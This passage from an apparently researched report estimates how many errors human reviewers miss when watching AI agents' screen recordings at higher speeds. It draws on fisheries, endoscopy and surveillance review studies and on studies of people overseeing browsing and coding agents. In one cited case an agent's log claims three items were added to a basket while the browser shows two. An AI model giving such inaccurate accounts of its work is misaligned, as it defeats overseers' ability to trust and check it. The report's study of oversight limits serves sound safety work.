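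The combined figure for 16×, by contrast, is too high, because Reviewer 3, who lost the least, watched 46 of the 72 hauls at that speed. Giving each reviewer equal weight lowers it from 69% to 60% but hardly changes the figures for 4× and 8×.

All three reviewers did worse at 16× than at 8×, but on different hauls. Stahl and Carnes had planned for two reviewers to watch each of 89 hauls, one at 4× and one at 16×, but the contractor delivered incomplete data. All the 8× hauls came from three other trips. Even at 8×, Reviewer 2 counted 56% of the discarded catch on one trip and 84% on another. Reviewers also differed by up to 20 percentage points on the same 30 hauls at the same speed. Stahl and Carnes say that differences between trips and reviewers may be larger than those between speeds, and that it is hard to draw conclusions about the best speed.

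Some of the shortfall would occur at any playback speed, because observers can see farther than the cameras and crews often cut sharks loose before they come into the cameras' view. Sharks make up about a quarter of the discarded catch. In an earlier study at 8×, reviewers counted 89% as many animals as the observers. Excluding discarded sharks and two kinds of fish that have no market value, the figure was 97%.

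#### The slowest speed had the most surprising misses

When reviewers missed a protected animal, Stahl and Carnes could check whether it was visible in the video. Reviewers found 13 of 14 sea turtles at 4× and all 15 at 16×. They also missed a dolphin at 4×. Sea turtles usually stay in view for some time because crews must bring them alongside or on board to remove the fishing gear.

Both misses at 4× happened because reviewers skipped footage, which their instructions forbade. The sensors showed that the reel had stopped, and the reviewers assumed that the crew was untangling gear, but the crew was freeing the animals. Stahl and Carnes suspect that reviewers at 4× lost focus or rushed because they were making slow progress. This is a guess based on two cases, but the misses don't show that a turtle is harder to see at 4×, because the reviewers skipped the relevant footage.

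The result was the opposite for seabirds, which are smaller. At 4×, reviewers found all three albatrosses visible in the footage, but at 16× they found only one of two. The one they missed was visible only briefly.

NOAA Fisheries, the US government agency responsible for the programme, summarises the study more confidently than Stahl and Carnes do. It calls 8× optimal, 4× too slow for reviewers to stay focused and 16× too fast to catch everything. It also says reviewers identified 99% of retained fish. That figure may come from the average ratio of 0.99 at 8×, but a ratio below 1 means the reviewers counted more fish than the observer. The ratio can't show that they found 99% of the fish, since extra counts can cancel out misses.

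Stahl and Carnes advise against 16× playback where discarded catch or protected animals matter. They also recommend that reviewers watch for no more than six hours a day, take breaks and have other duties. Programmes, they add, should audit whether reviewers watch all the footage.

### What predicts the loss?

The table combines results from both fields. The speeds for capsule endoscopy assume two recorded images per second. Figures above 100% mean that reviewers counted more fish than the observer did.

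| Field | Event | Speeds compared | Found at slowest | Found at fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule endoscopy | One image of enlarged blood vessels | 5×, 7.5×, 12.5× | 75% | 37% |
| Fisheries | Fish that the crew kept | 4×, 8×, 16× | 103% | 101% |
| Fisheries | Discarded catch | 4×, 8×, 16× | 79% | 69% |
| Fisheries | Sea turtles visible in the footage | 4×, 8×, 16× | 13 of 14 | 15 of 15 |
| Fisheries | Albatrosses visible in the footage | 4×, 16× | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

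Time on screen predicts most of the differences in how much reviewers miss, and playback speed alone predicts much less. The crew needs time to land and handle a fish that it keeps, so the fish is still visible for long enough at 16×, while a discarded fish may drop off the hook within moments. The capsule images were on screen for the shortest time and had the largest loss. Reviewers found kept fish as reliably at 16× as at 4×, but capsule readers found a third less at 7.5× than at 5×.

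Size probably matters too, but these studies can't separate its effect from that of duration, because kept fish are large and stay in view, while the missed albatross was small and visible only briefly.

Showing reviewers more images at once can help or hurt. People watching up to 16 surveillance screens found less as the number of screens grew, but capsule readers did better with four images than with one. The extra surveillance screens added more to watch, while the capsule software spread the same images out and left each one up for longer. Going from two images to four helped capsule readers very little, although it again doubled each image's time on screen. Perhaps time was no longer the main limit, or the effort of searching four images used up most of the gain.

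Training explains less of the difference between reviewers than one might expect. Capsule experts counted no more images than novices. The three fisheries reviewers differed widely although all had worked as observers on the boats, and Stahl and Carnes attribute this to attention span and to how well each person understood the handling of fish on different boats. Rondonotti, however, thinks a highly experienced doctor can read faster than a beginner. That may be true for difficult abnormalities, but an organisation should test its senior reviewers before assuming they can safely work at higher speeds.

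### How similar is this to reviewing a screen recording?

Capsule footage resembles an agent's recording when the recording consists of separate screenshots. With one screenshot every five seconds, 8× playback shows only 1.6 images per second, far below the doctors' limit of 10. But that limit can't be applied to screenshots, because a doctor can often judge a picture of the intestine by its colours and shapes, whereas a reviewer may have to read a screenshot. The effect of showing several images at once is more likely to hold with screenshots, at least for pop-up windows and other things a reviewer can recognise without reading.

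Fisheries review is closer to reviewing recordings of an agent. Reviewers watch hours of repetitive video for a few important moments, pause when they see something, and have a log beside the picture. But the events are much easier to see, because a fish is large and moves, and the crew changes its behaviour when something is on the line. A wrong digit in a form doesn't move, and the agent may carry on as before. The results for kept fish are therefore a poor guide to how well reviewers would catch such a mistake at 16×. Discarded catch is a better comparison, although it still involves movement and no text.

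The skipped turtle is probably the most useful case for anyone who reviews an agent's work with a log of its actions. The sensor data correctly showed that the reel had stopped, but the reviewer wrongly concluded that nothing important was happening. A log that shows no clicks for three minutes could mislead a reviewer in the same way, for example if an error message appeared on the screen during that time.

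## Does slowing down only where something happens reduce the loss?

The fisheries reviewers who skipped footage because the reel had stopped missed a turtle and a dolphin, but they had a sensible reason for skipping. Little happens in most of a long recording, so a player could speed through the quiet parts and slow down for the rest, which researchers call adaptive fast-forward. Kurzhals gives the examples of company premises at night and a railway station that is crowded only at certain hours. Höferlin, Pflüger and colleagues point out in *Learning a Visual Attention Model for Adaptive Fast-Forward in Video Surveillance* (2012) that at a constant speed, people have too much to watch in the busy periods and are bored in the idle ones.

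Suppose the 240 moments that deserved a look in the earlier example all fall within 15 busy minutes of the hour. At a constant 8×, they appear on screen at 128 per minute, or more than two per second. If the player slows to 2× for the busy minutes, the rate falls to 32 per minute. Whether the reviewer then misses less depends on whether the software correctly identifies the busy minutes.

### How the software sets the speed

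The simplest rules for when to slow down use movement. Peker and Divakaran (2003), in *An Extended Framework for Adaptive Playback-Based Video Summarization*, vary playback speed with the amount of motion, so that the viewer sees a constant pace. They say this works best when the motion is fairly simple and the background mostly still, as in surveillance video. They add other cues, such as faces, speech and music.

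In *SmartPlayer* (2009), Cheng, Luo and colleagues describe software that plays footage more slowly as movement increases. It estimates how far each pixel has moved since the previous frame and averages the result over the whole picture. Playback runs at 16× when nothing moves and slows to 1× when the average reaches the maximum they found in a large set of clips.

Movement is an unreliable sign of activity when the picture is grainy. A camera sensor adds random variation, called noise, to each pixel, and this noise is strongest in the dark. Two frames of an empty corridor at night can differ almost everywhere, and a motion rule may treat the difference as activity. The Stuttgart group therefore published a rule in 2011 that measures how much information each new frame adds, using the symmetrised Rényi divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as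 they become more different.

A simplified example shows how such a measure can discount noise. Suppose that noise alone visibly changes 1% of the pixels between two frames, so the distribution for a still scene is 1% changed and 99% unchanged. For each new frame, the software compares the actual shares with these. In one simple form of the Rényi divergence, the formula is

D = −2 × log₂(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂)),

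where p₁ and p₂ are the changed and unchanged shares in the new frame and q₁ and q₂ are the shares that noise would produce. If 5% of the pixels change, D is about 0.023 bits. If 20% change, it is about 0.195 bits, more than eight times as much. With a grainier camera, on which noise alone changes 5% of the pixels, the frame with 5% changed pixels has a D of exactly zero, and the player has no reason to slow down.

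To deliver information at a steady rate, the player then uses

playback speed = target rate ÷ information per second of recording,

up to some maximum, because a perfectly still scene would otherwise call for infinite speed. If the target puts the 5% stretch at 16× on the less grainy camera, the 20% stretch plays at about 1.9×.

Peker and Divakaran (2004), in *Adaptive Fast Playback-Based Video Skimming Using a Compressed-Domain Visual Complexity Measure*, set the speed of each segment by how fast a person could still take it in. They also propose keeping the speed and smoothing the picture until it is simple enough to follow. Smoothing resembles the frame blending that did poorly in the Stuttgart search task, so slowing down seems safer for reviewers.

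Newer systems learn the speed from examples, but they aim to make sped-up video look natural. *SpeedNet* speeds up videos with less of the jittery motion that uniform speed-up causes. *Video-ReTime* (2022) starts from the observation that a person running looks wrong at high speed, whereas a car driving steadily or a static scene does not. Such software could make a recording more pleasant to watch and still speed past a form with a wrong digit, since a still form looks natural at any speed.

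### Three rules on four clips

Höferlin, Pflüger and colleagues compared the motion rule, the information rule and a new rule of their own. To build the new rule, they recorded where nine people looked while watching street and outdoor videos, which gave 36,717 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot). Their software learned what the picture tends to look like at those spots. The rule plays a frame more slowly when more of the picture is likely to attract the eye.

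Höferlin and colleagues ran all three rules (motion, information and eye-tracking) on four surveillance clips, adjusting them so that each clip took equally long to play under every rule. The motion and information rules both worked well on two clear airport recordings. When the researchers added artificial noise to one of these, the motion rule failed but the information rule still worked. Both failed on a dark, grainy night recording, the motion rule because of the noise and the information rule because of the low contrast. Only the eye-tracking rule slowed playback when people appeared in that recording.

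The comparison is good evidence of which moments each rule would have slowed down for, but it doesn't measure misses, because nobody searched the resulting videos for anything. The group's 2011 user study favoured the information rule over the motion rule, but it was qualitative and didn't give a hit rate.

The eye-tracking rule also has limits for review. The nine viewers had no task, so the rule predicts what catches the eye of somebody who isn't looking for anything in particular. The researchers removed a group of fixations on places where nothing was happening, but participants said they had used these places as lookout points to notice changes elsewhere in the scene. The rule also doesn't use earlier footage, so it can't slow down for a price that contradicts one shown ten minutes earlier.

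### Simpler versions

Reviewers can get a basic form of adaptive playback without this mathematics. ManualsOnline's *Searching for Motion*, a page from a manual for camera software, describes a fast-forward button. Playback returns to 1× four seconds before detected motion and stays there until the viewer presses the button again. Viewers can turn the slowing off.

The four seconds of warning are possible because the software can look ahead in a recording, which it can't do with a live camera. If the player slowed down only after a change, the reviewer would see the old state at high speed and the new one at normal speed, which would make it harder to see what changed.

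Session replay tools, which reconstruct a visitor's actions on a website, commonly offer a cruder form of adaptive playback that skips periods when the visitor was idle. If the software looks only for clicks, scrolling and typing, it will also skip a message that appeared by itself while the visitor was waiting.

### How much time it saves

When the playback speed varies or the reviewer pauses, the speed setting no longer describes the whole review. A fairer figure is the effective speed-up, the recording's length divided by the total review time, including pauses and replays.

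A 60-minute recording might have 45 still minutes, played at 16×, and 15 active minutes, played at 2×. The still part takes 2.8 minutes and the active part 7.5, so the review takes 10.3 minutes, an effective speed-up of 5.8×. If the software has classified every minute correctly, every change plays at 2×.

The active part accounts for most of the viewing time, so the saving depends heavily on how much of the recording is active:

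| Active minutes out of 60 | Viewing time | Effective speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.4 min | 9.4× |
| 15 | 10.3 min | 5.8× |
| 30 | 16.9 min | 3.6× |
| 45 | 23.4 min | 2.6× |

Skipping the 45 still minutes would shorten the review from 10.3 to 7.5 minutes. Saving less than three minutes doesn't seem worth the risk of missing something the software wrongly marked as still. Playing those parts at 8× instead of 16× would add another 2.8 minutes and double the time anything in them is on screen.

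Suppose a reviewer instead plays the whole recording at 8× and pauses ten times for 30 seconds. Playback takes 7.5 minutes and the pauses take five, for an effective speed-up of 4.8×. If the reviewer also rewinds at each pause and replays ten seconds at normal speed, the total is 14.2 minutes, or 4.2×. This takes longer than the adaptive review, but the reviewer still first sees everything at 8×. The pauses help the reviewer understand events they have already noticed, but don't help them find the ones they missed.

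Constant playback at 5.8× takes as long as the adaptive review, so comparing the two shows the effect of varying the speed. If an event needs about 0.25 seconds on screen to get one look, constant playback allows that for any event that lasted at least 1.5 seconds. Adaptive playback lowers this minimum to half a second in the active minutes but raises it to four seconds in the still ones. An error that appeared for one second while the agent was busy becomes easier to catch, while a message that stayed up for three seconds in a stretch classified as still becomes harder. Adaptive playback therefore moves the losses into the parts that the software classifies as still, and the reviewer gains only if few important events happen there.

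### What viewers of SmartPlayer understood and missed

Cheng and colleagues tested their player on people, but they measured understanding, not missed events. They first watched ten people fast-forward through videos. These people preferred gradual changes of speed and didn't want to skip anything on a first viewing, because the parts between events helped them follow what was going on. The player therefore changed speed gradually and never skipped footage. It slowed down for events such as a hit in baseball or a pedestrian in surveillance footage. The researchers had marked these events by hand, so the test shows how the player works when event detection is nearly perfect.

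Twenty people then watched ten-minute clips of baseball, news and surveillance footage. Each used three players: SmartPlayer, an ordinary player with manual speed control, and a player that showed only the marked events. After each clip they answered five true-or-false questions.

Cheng and colleagues found that viewers finished sooner with SmartPlayer than with the ordinary player and, on average, understood almost as much. The events-only player was fastest, but its viewers missed important things that nobody had marked as events. In the baseball clips, people who saw the parts in between mentioned coaches coming onto the field to argue, broken bats and the crowd doing a wave. For surveillance footage, viewers still preferred the events-only player because they found the rest so dull.

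The comparison with the events-only player favours playing quiet parts quickly over cutting them. This is the most useful result for reviewers, who often can't list in advance what might go wrong. The comparison with the ordinary player is weaker evidence. It used only five true-or-false questions, and a viewer who guessed would get about half of them right, so it is unlikely to reveal a small loss. Viewers also took different amounts of time with the two players, so the test can't show whether people understand more with adaptive playback than with constant playback of the same total length. Cheng and colleagues conclude that SmartPlayer does not make viewers miss any interesting content, but a small comprehension test can't establish that.

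Text limited the speed in this study too. People watching dramas and news with subtitles kept to speeds at which they could read the subtitles, roughly 2× to 5×. The player's motion rule could not account for this.

### Small changes on a still screen

Rules based on movement or changed pixels suit footage of car parks better than recordings of computer screens. If an agent replaces one word in a form, and the word occupies 80 by 20 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen, less than 0.1% of the picture changes. A player that runs at 16× when nothing changes and slows evenly to 1× as the changed area rises to a tenth of the picture would show this edit at 15.9×. It would drop to 1× when a new page replaces half of the picture, even if the page contains nothing of interest.

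A more sensitive rule also slows the player down for changes that don't matter. A 40 by 40 pixel loading spinner covers the same area as the word, so a player that slows down for the edit also slows down for the spinner. If the page takes three minutes to load, playing that at 2× adds 90 seconds to the review. Because the rule uses only pixels, it can't easily improve its hit rate without worsening its false alarm rate, or the reverse.

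A player that slows down when the screen changes can still leave too little time to read new text. For example, a page with 60 words appears and stays open for two minutes. The player slows when the page appears, then speeds up to 16× because nothing else moves. The page is then visible for 7.5 seconds, long enough to read about 30 words. A player for screen recordings should therefore allow time to read new text, which here means playing at no more than 8×.

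When the recording is of an agent, a log usually shows when the agent clicked or typed, which is better evidence than the pixels. A player could slow down around each logged action, and would then slow down for the one-word edit. It should also slow down for changes on the screen that no logged action explains. Neither signal helps with an omission, such as a box the agent should have ticked but didn't, because there is no action or change to slow down for.

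### Trusting the player too much

The camera-software manual describes the slowdown as a cue that motion is about to appear. This cue saves effort, but reviewers may learn to relax whenever it is absent. They would then miss events in the fast parts both because the events are on screen only briefly and because they are no longer watching closely. A slowdown rule designed for street scenes might well be right less than 70% of the time on a screen full of text, and an aid that unreliable can be worse than no aid.

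A player that adapts to its user can also pick up a reviewer's bad habits. Whenever a viewer changed the speed for a type of event, SmartPlayer moved its own setting 5% of the way towards the viewer's choice. One correction from 1× to 8× would raise the setting to only 1.35×, but about 14 would take it halfway to 8×. This is convenient for sports fans, but if a reviewer tired of checking permission dialogs keeps speeding them up, the player will play them faster and faster. Cheng and colleagues report that people sometimes sped up an event by accident, and that some events were too short for them to train the player to slow down again.

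Viewers also don't always notice that the speed has changed, so the same walk can look calm at one moment and frantic the next. Kurzhals built three speed indicators: a speedometer in the corner, a border that changes colour, and stripes across the picture like those of an old video recorder. He expected the speedometer to convey the speed best but distract viewers most. His test collected viewers' impressions but didn't measure whether the indicators helped them find more events.

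### Marking candidates on the screen

Software that can find likely events can also mark them, for example with a box, so the viewer doesn't have to search the picture. This could make up for some of the time lost to faster playback. The Stuttgart highlighting experiment, in which people searched for a cartoon figure that appeared for four seconds at a time, gives little support for this, but it wasn't a hard test.

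Participants averaged an F1 score of 0.95 with plain video and 0.94 when red boxes surrounded every person and vehicle and the background was darker. Two displays that shrank objects to a uniform size averaged 0.84 and 0.85, and the one that averaged 0.84 was significantly worse than plain video. Kurzhals and colleagues report that nearly all errors were misses. With no false presses, an F1 of 0.95 would mean that viewers found about 90% of the figures, so the boxes could have helped only with the remaining 10%. The researchers suggest that shorter appearances might have revealed a difference. At 8×, the same figure would have been visible for half a second, and a box showing where to look might matter much more.

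Kurzhals and colleagues scored how evenly viewers spread their attention. A score of 1 means every object gets its fair share, and 2 means objects typically get twice or half their share. Attention was more even with boxes (1.52) than with plain video (1.70). Participants also ranked the boxes first for watching over a long period, well ahead of plain video. But the boxes hadn't helped them find more, so reviewers' preference for highlights is poor evidence that highlights work.

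The capsule endoscopy trials are more encouraging. Doctors who saw only the images that software had picked out found more abnormalities in far less time. That software had learned to recognise disease, whereas the Stuttgart boxes marked everything that moved, which showed viewers where the objects were but not which one mattered. For an agent's recording, a box around each changed word or number would fall between the two. It would show changes that a page load can hide, but the reviewer would still have to judge whether they were right.

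The experiment also didn't test the effect of errors in the marking. Kurzhals and colleagues had corrected the positions of the objects by hand, and the cartoon figure always replaced a marked person or vehicle, so no participant had to find something outside a box. Software that marks changes automatically will miss some, and reviewers who have learned to look inside the boxes may be less likely to notice those than if there were no boxes.

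## How much would be missed in an AI agent's screen recording at two to eight times speed?

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have counted what people miss when they review recordings of a computer-use agent at different playback speeds. Any answer is therefore an estimate. It can draw on studies of people supervising agents, measurements of how long agents leave each screen open, and data on what viewers of other footage noticed when something was on screen for a given time.

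### How often people notice what an agent does

The closest experiment used recordings but didn't compare speeds. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people supervise OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, by watching recorded runs. Each website contained one of 16 manipulative designs, such as a setting that was already switched on or an item slipped into the shopping basket. Participants could approve the agent's actions by letting the video play, or object by skipping the task. Each person supervised eight tasks and did the other eight themselves, so about 11 people encountered each design in each condition.

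Supervisors avoided the pre-selected settings 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. They avoided hidden information in only 33% of cases and forced registration in 25%. Tang and colleagues count 14 traps that people were less likely to fall for when supervising, but the two groups tied at 100% on four of those. Supervisors did better on ten traps and worse on two.

These rates are a poor measure of what the supervisors noticed. Many stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a trap they had never identified. When people were asked whether they had been aware of a manipulative design, 66% of the answers were "no" when they supervised and 59% when they worked alone. Several supervisors had looked only at the product the agent picked. Eight people said they switched between the agent's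 written plan and the screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, first watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium. In six participants' sessions, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and three of the six noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two people noticed that, one because the software prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

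In a later experiment, 12 other people reviewed finished runs. They had the agent's answer, its written log and all its screenshots, and could open the websites themselves. They took just under four minutes per task on average. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply that, with the ordinary display, participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers and two of 24 correct ones. That is a hit rate of 54%, a false alarm rate of 8% and a d′ of about 1.5. They weren't watching video, so playback speed can't explain the 11 wrong answers they accepted.

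*Task-State Governance* (2026) compared two interfaces in a user study by replaying recorded runs, so that the agent's steps and errors came at the same moments in both. Researchers could run the missing direct test of speed the same way, with two playback speeds in place of the two interfaces.

### How long an agent leaves each screen open

A mistake often stays visible at least until the agent's next action, so slow agents are easier to review. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two open-source agents on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. One, Agent S2, took 50 steps and over 40 minutes to set up a restricted user account, or over 48 seconds per step. On average, Agent S2 spent about 3% of its time taking screenshots and carrying out actions, and the other agent spent about 1%. Most of the rest went on planning and checking, so the screen was probably still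 for most of each recording.

Agents have since become much faster. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, measured 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. It sent its actions in 5.9 batches per task, about one every 15 seconds. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview took between eight and nine seconds per step at the two settings for which they give the number of steps. Dividing these averages by the playback speed gives the time a reviewer has for each step:

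| Agent | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, one long task | 48 s | 24 s | 12 s | 6 s |
| GPT-6 Astra (low), per batch | 15 s | 7.6 s | 3.8 s | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 8.5 s | 4.3 s | 2.1 s | 1.1 s |

At 8× speed, a reviewer of Astra's work gets about seven looks at an average step, or time to read about eight words. That is plenty for noticing that a different program has opened, but not much for checking a form.

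Some screens appear for much less time than the average. When an agent sends several actions at once, the computer carries them out one after another without waiting for the model. Processing Astra's actions took 12.7 seconds per task, or about two seconds per batch. A window that opens and closes within a batch may therefore last less than two seconds, which is less than a quarter of a second at 8×. Aggarwal and colleagues also had Astra send one action at a time, at a higher reasoning setting. Its score stayed the same, but its average time per task rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Somebody who plans to review every run might accept that delay, because each action would stay on screen long enough to check.

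Some recordings have the waiting time cut out. According to *Computer Use*, a documentation page for the coding tool Warp, the company removes the stretches in which its agent is thinking or idle and plays the rest at normal speed. If only the 12.7 seconds of processing remained from one of Astra's 89.5-second tasks, the recording would be about a seventh as long as the run, and watching it at 2× would be an effective speed-up of about 14×. A real cut may keep more, but a reviewer needs to know whether a recording has been shortened before choosing a speed.

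### Three kinds of event

What a reviewer misses depends on the kind of event. The estimate uses one example of each of three kinds:

- **A lasting change.** The agent opens the wrong file and leaves it open for 20 seconds.
- **Text that has to be read.** A dialog with 20 words stays open for six seconds.
- **A brief change.** A notice appears for one second and disappears by itself.

For the lasting and the brief change, the important quantity is how many looks the reviewer gets. With a quarter of a second per look, an event offers four looks for every second on screen. If each look has the same chance p of catching the event, then

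share missed = (1 − p)^(4 × recorded duration ÷ playback speed).

In the favourable case, p is 0.75 for an obvious event. This value fits the results of the capsule endoscopy readers, who knew what they were looking for. They counted 85% of the images shown for 0.4 seconds and 23% of those shown for 0.04 seconds, and the formula gives 89% and 20%.

The unfavourable case is an event that doesn't stand out, such as the wrong file name in a title bar. Its p of 0.05 is a judgement. In the change-blindness example of the statue and the wall, viewers needed more than 11 seconds on average, or about 44 looks, which suggests a p of about 0.02. The p for a file name is probably higher, because a still screen has no flickering blanks to hide it and a reviewer usually knows which file the agent was supposed to use.

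A reviewer who reads four words per second has time for the whole 20-word dialog at normal speed, but for only about 12 words at 2×, 6 at 4× and 3 at 8×. In the favourable case, the reviewer starts reading at once, and the word that matters is equally likely to be any of the first ten. In the unfavourable case, it is equally likely to be any of the 20, and the reviewer first needs half a second of viewing time to find the dialog.

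The estimate also makes these assumptions:

- The recording is continuous video, and the player shows evenly spaced frames, not just key frames.
- The picture is sharp enough to read.
- The reviewer watches throughout and never pauses, rewinds or looks away.
- The event leaves no trace that the reviewer could find later, either on the screen or in a log.
- "Missed" means that the reviewer didn't see the event or didn't reach the word that mattered. Recognising a mistake comes on top of that.

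| Share missed | Case | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong file open for 20 s | Favourable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Unfavourable | 2% | 13% | 36% | 60% |
| 20-word dialog open for 6 s | Favourable | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| | Unfavourable | 0% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Notice shown for 1 s | Favourable | 0% | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| | Unfavourable | 81% | 90% | 95% | 97% |

Playback speed matters most for dialogs. A reviewer at normal speed reads the whole message, but at 4× misses two in five dialogs even in the favourable case. For the lasting change, speed matters only if the change is hard to spot. For the brief notice, it matters mostly if the notice is easy to spot, because reviewers usually miss an inconspicuous one-second notice even at normal speed.

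The two cases aren't strict limits. A reviewer who has seen a dialog many times may recognise it at a glance at 8×, while a dialog whose meaning depends on every word is missed at 2× and above. If the true p for an inconspicuous change is 0.02 instead of 0.05, the reviewer would miss 82% of wrong files at 8× instead of 60%.

Many of an agent's errors are probably closer to the unfavourable case. *OS-Omni* (2026), a set of tests for computer-use agents, lists typical mistakes by agents that work only from screenshots, including clicking a neighbouring button, picking the wrong cell and misreading text. The wrong clicks occur especially in dense office files. A number in the wrong cell of a full spreadsheet may stay visible for minutes without standing out.

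The recording format can change all these figures. With one screenshot every five seconds, four in five of the one-second notices would be missing from the recording, whatever the playback speed. The dialog would always appear in at least one image, but at 8× the reviewer would still have time to read only a few words.

### How the mix of events moves the total

An overall figure requires an assumption about how common each kind of event is. The table shows the share missed for three invented mixes, from the favourable to the unfavourable case:

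| Mix (lasting / text / brief) | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly lasting (80 / 10 / 10) | 0–9% | 1–24% | 7–46% | 12–67% |
| Equal shares | 0–28% | 2–51% | 22–70% | 40–84% |
| Mostly short-lived (20 / 40 / 40) | 0–33% | 3–59% | 26–77% | 48–89% |

The mix of events can matter as much as the speed. In the favourable case, a reviewer at 8× whose footage contains mostly lasting events misses 12% of them, while a reviewer at 4× whose footage contains mostly short-lived events misses 26%. A figure such as "8× misses a third" would therefore be meaningless without a description of the events.

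For an agent that takes 15 seconds between batches of actions, the first mix seems the most plausible, since the result of each action usually stays on screen while the agent plans the next step. The 12% in the favourable case is a reasonable guess for a reviewer watching for big, obvious departures from the task, but far too optimistic for one who has to catch small errors. If software has cut the waiting time from the recording, the third mix is a much closer match, because events that would have stayed on screen during the wait become brief.

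The ranges are wide mainly because nobody has measured how easy agents' mistakes are to notice. Measuring that would narrow the ranges more than further research on how fast people read.

### What pausing can recover

The table assumes that the reviewer never pauses. Pausing would mainly help them recover text, because a dialog is usually large enough to notice even when it passes too quickly to read. If the reviewer noticed every dialog and went back to read it, the loss in the mix with equal shares would fall from 40–84% to 17–52% at 8×, and from 22–70% to 8–44% at 4×. This is the most that pausing could achieve, because reviewers wouldn't pause for something they hadn't noticed, such as a file name.

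At 8×, the dialog is on screen for three quarters of a second, and the reviewer needs about half a second to find it. Pausing in time is difficult, so they will usually have to rewind. If an hour of recording contains 30 such dialogs, replaying them at normal speed takes three minutes. The review then takes 10.5 minutes, an effective speed-up of 5.7×.

Playing the whole hour at 4× without pausing takes 15 minutes and loses 22–70% of the events. By this estimate, playing it at 8× with replays is faster and loses fewer events, as long as the reviewer notices when there is something to read. It would no longer lose fewer events if reviewers failed to read more than about one dialog in five, at least in the favourable case. That doesn't seem unlikely, because students who watched fast lectures often misjudged how much they had understood. The eight supervisors also often missed Operator's actions,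 even though they could have paused the video.

Even so, the comparison suggests that a reviewer with only 15 minutes should use some of that time for pauses instead of slowing down the whole recording.

### Does the estimate fit what happened elsewhere?

Results from other fields support parts of the estimate and contradict others. The capsule endoscopy results can't be used to test the estimate, because the favourable value of p came from them.

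The search experiments on surveillance footage mostly fit the formula. In the Stuttgart pilot study, people found nearly every cartoon figure at 16×, as the favourable case predicts for a known target that takes several seconds to cross the picture. In the laboratory's later experiment at normal speed, each figure appeared for four seconds and viewers missed about 10%. For that experiment, the formula predicts almost no loss in the favourable case and a 44% loss in the unfavourable one. A p of about 0.13 would give the observed 10%.

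That value gives a middle estimate, in which a reviewer would miss 6% of the wrong files at 4× and 24% at 8×. The reviewer would also miss more than half of the one-second notices at normal speed. A reviewer who doesn't know which mistake to expect will probably do worse than viewers who searched for a known, moving figure.

The slide shows of key frames suggest that the favourable case is too optimistic at slower speeds. If viewers left nine of the ten absent objects blank, they recognised about 3.4 of the ten present at a twelfth of a second per image, close to the formula's 3.7. At a full second per image they recognised about 7.3, whereas the formula gives almost ten. More time doesn't help viewers who are looking at the wrong part of a picture or have forgotten what they saw, but the formula counts every look as a fresh chance.

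The fisheries results disagree more clearly with the formula. At 4×, reviewers counted 21% less discarded catch than the observer did. If that whole shortfall came from too few looks, the formula would predict shortfalls of 46% at 8× and 68% at 16×, but the actual ones were 18% and 31%. The comparison is rough because the cameras missed some fish, the hauls differed, and the reviewers could pause and check sensor data. But it is the only one with experienced reviewers and hours of footage, so the unfavourable figures at 8× may be too high for reviewers who use pauses and a log well.

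At low speeds, the formula instead underestimates misses because it assumes constant attention. It can't account for misses like the turtle and the dolphin, which reviewers at 4× skipped past, and its figures for 1× are probably too low for long recordings.

Students who watched lectures at 2× lost only a few points, far less than the 50% that the estimate gives for a dialog at that speed in the unfavourable case, because they could hear nearly every answer. Viewers of subtitled dramas and news chose speeds between roughly 2× and 5×, which is faster than the estimate supports for the dialog. But subtitles are short and appear where viewers expect them, so they take less time to read than the dialog.

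The estimate also leaves out comprehension failures, such as a reviewer not connecting a price on one page with a limit mentioned earlier. The lecture results are a guide to such failures only up to about 2.5× speed.

### Seeing an action and judging that it was wrong

A reviewer who sees the wrong file open for 20 seconds needs to know the task to recognize the mistake, whatever the playback speed.

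In the study of Magentic-UI, one participant noticed during the aquarium task that the agent was "not on the official website" and decided to trust it anyway. The three people who noticed the estimated youth price didn't get the right answer either. Another participant, who had asked for a pizza and extras, believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket, although the browser showed only two. In each case, the evidence was on the screen and slower playback wouldn't have changed the outcome.

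Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured where this process breaks down. They gave 36 people short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In the 43 cases they didn't fix, most never got as far as seeing evidence of the defect:

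| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the automatic checks | 6 |
| Made general checks that revealed nothing | 23 |
| Tested for a different, irrelevant problem | 5 |
| Saw evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

For the first 34 cases, a recording of the agent's screen might not have helped at any speed, because the screen may never have shown that the code was wrong. A reviewer would have had to read the code or run their own test. In the 35 cases where participants' tests exposed the defect, they overlooked it five times, or 14%, even though they had chosen and run the tests themselves. Someone watching another person or an agent work has less reason to know what a line of output means.

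Participants were no better at telling when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all requirements at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so knowledge of the subject made a large difference. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

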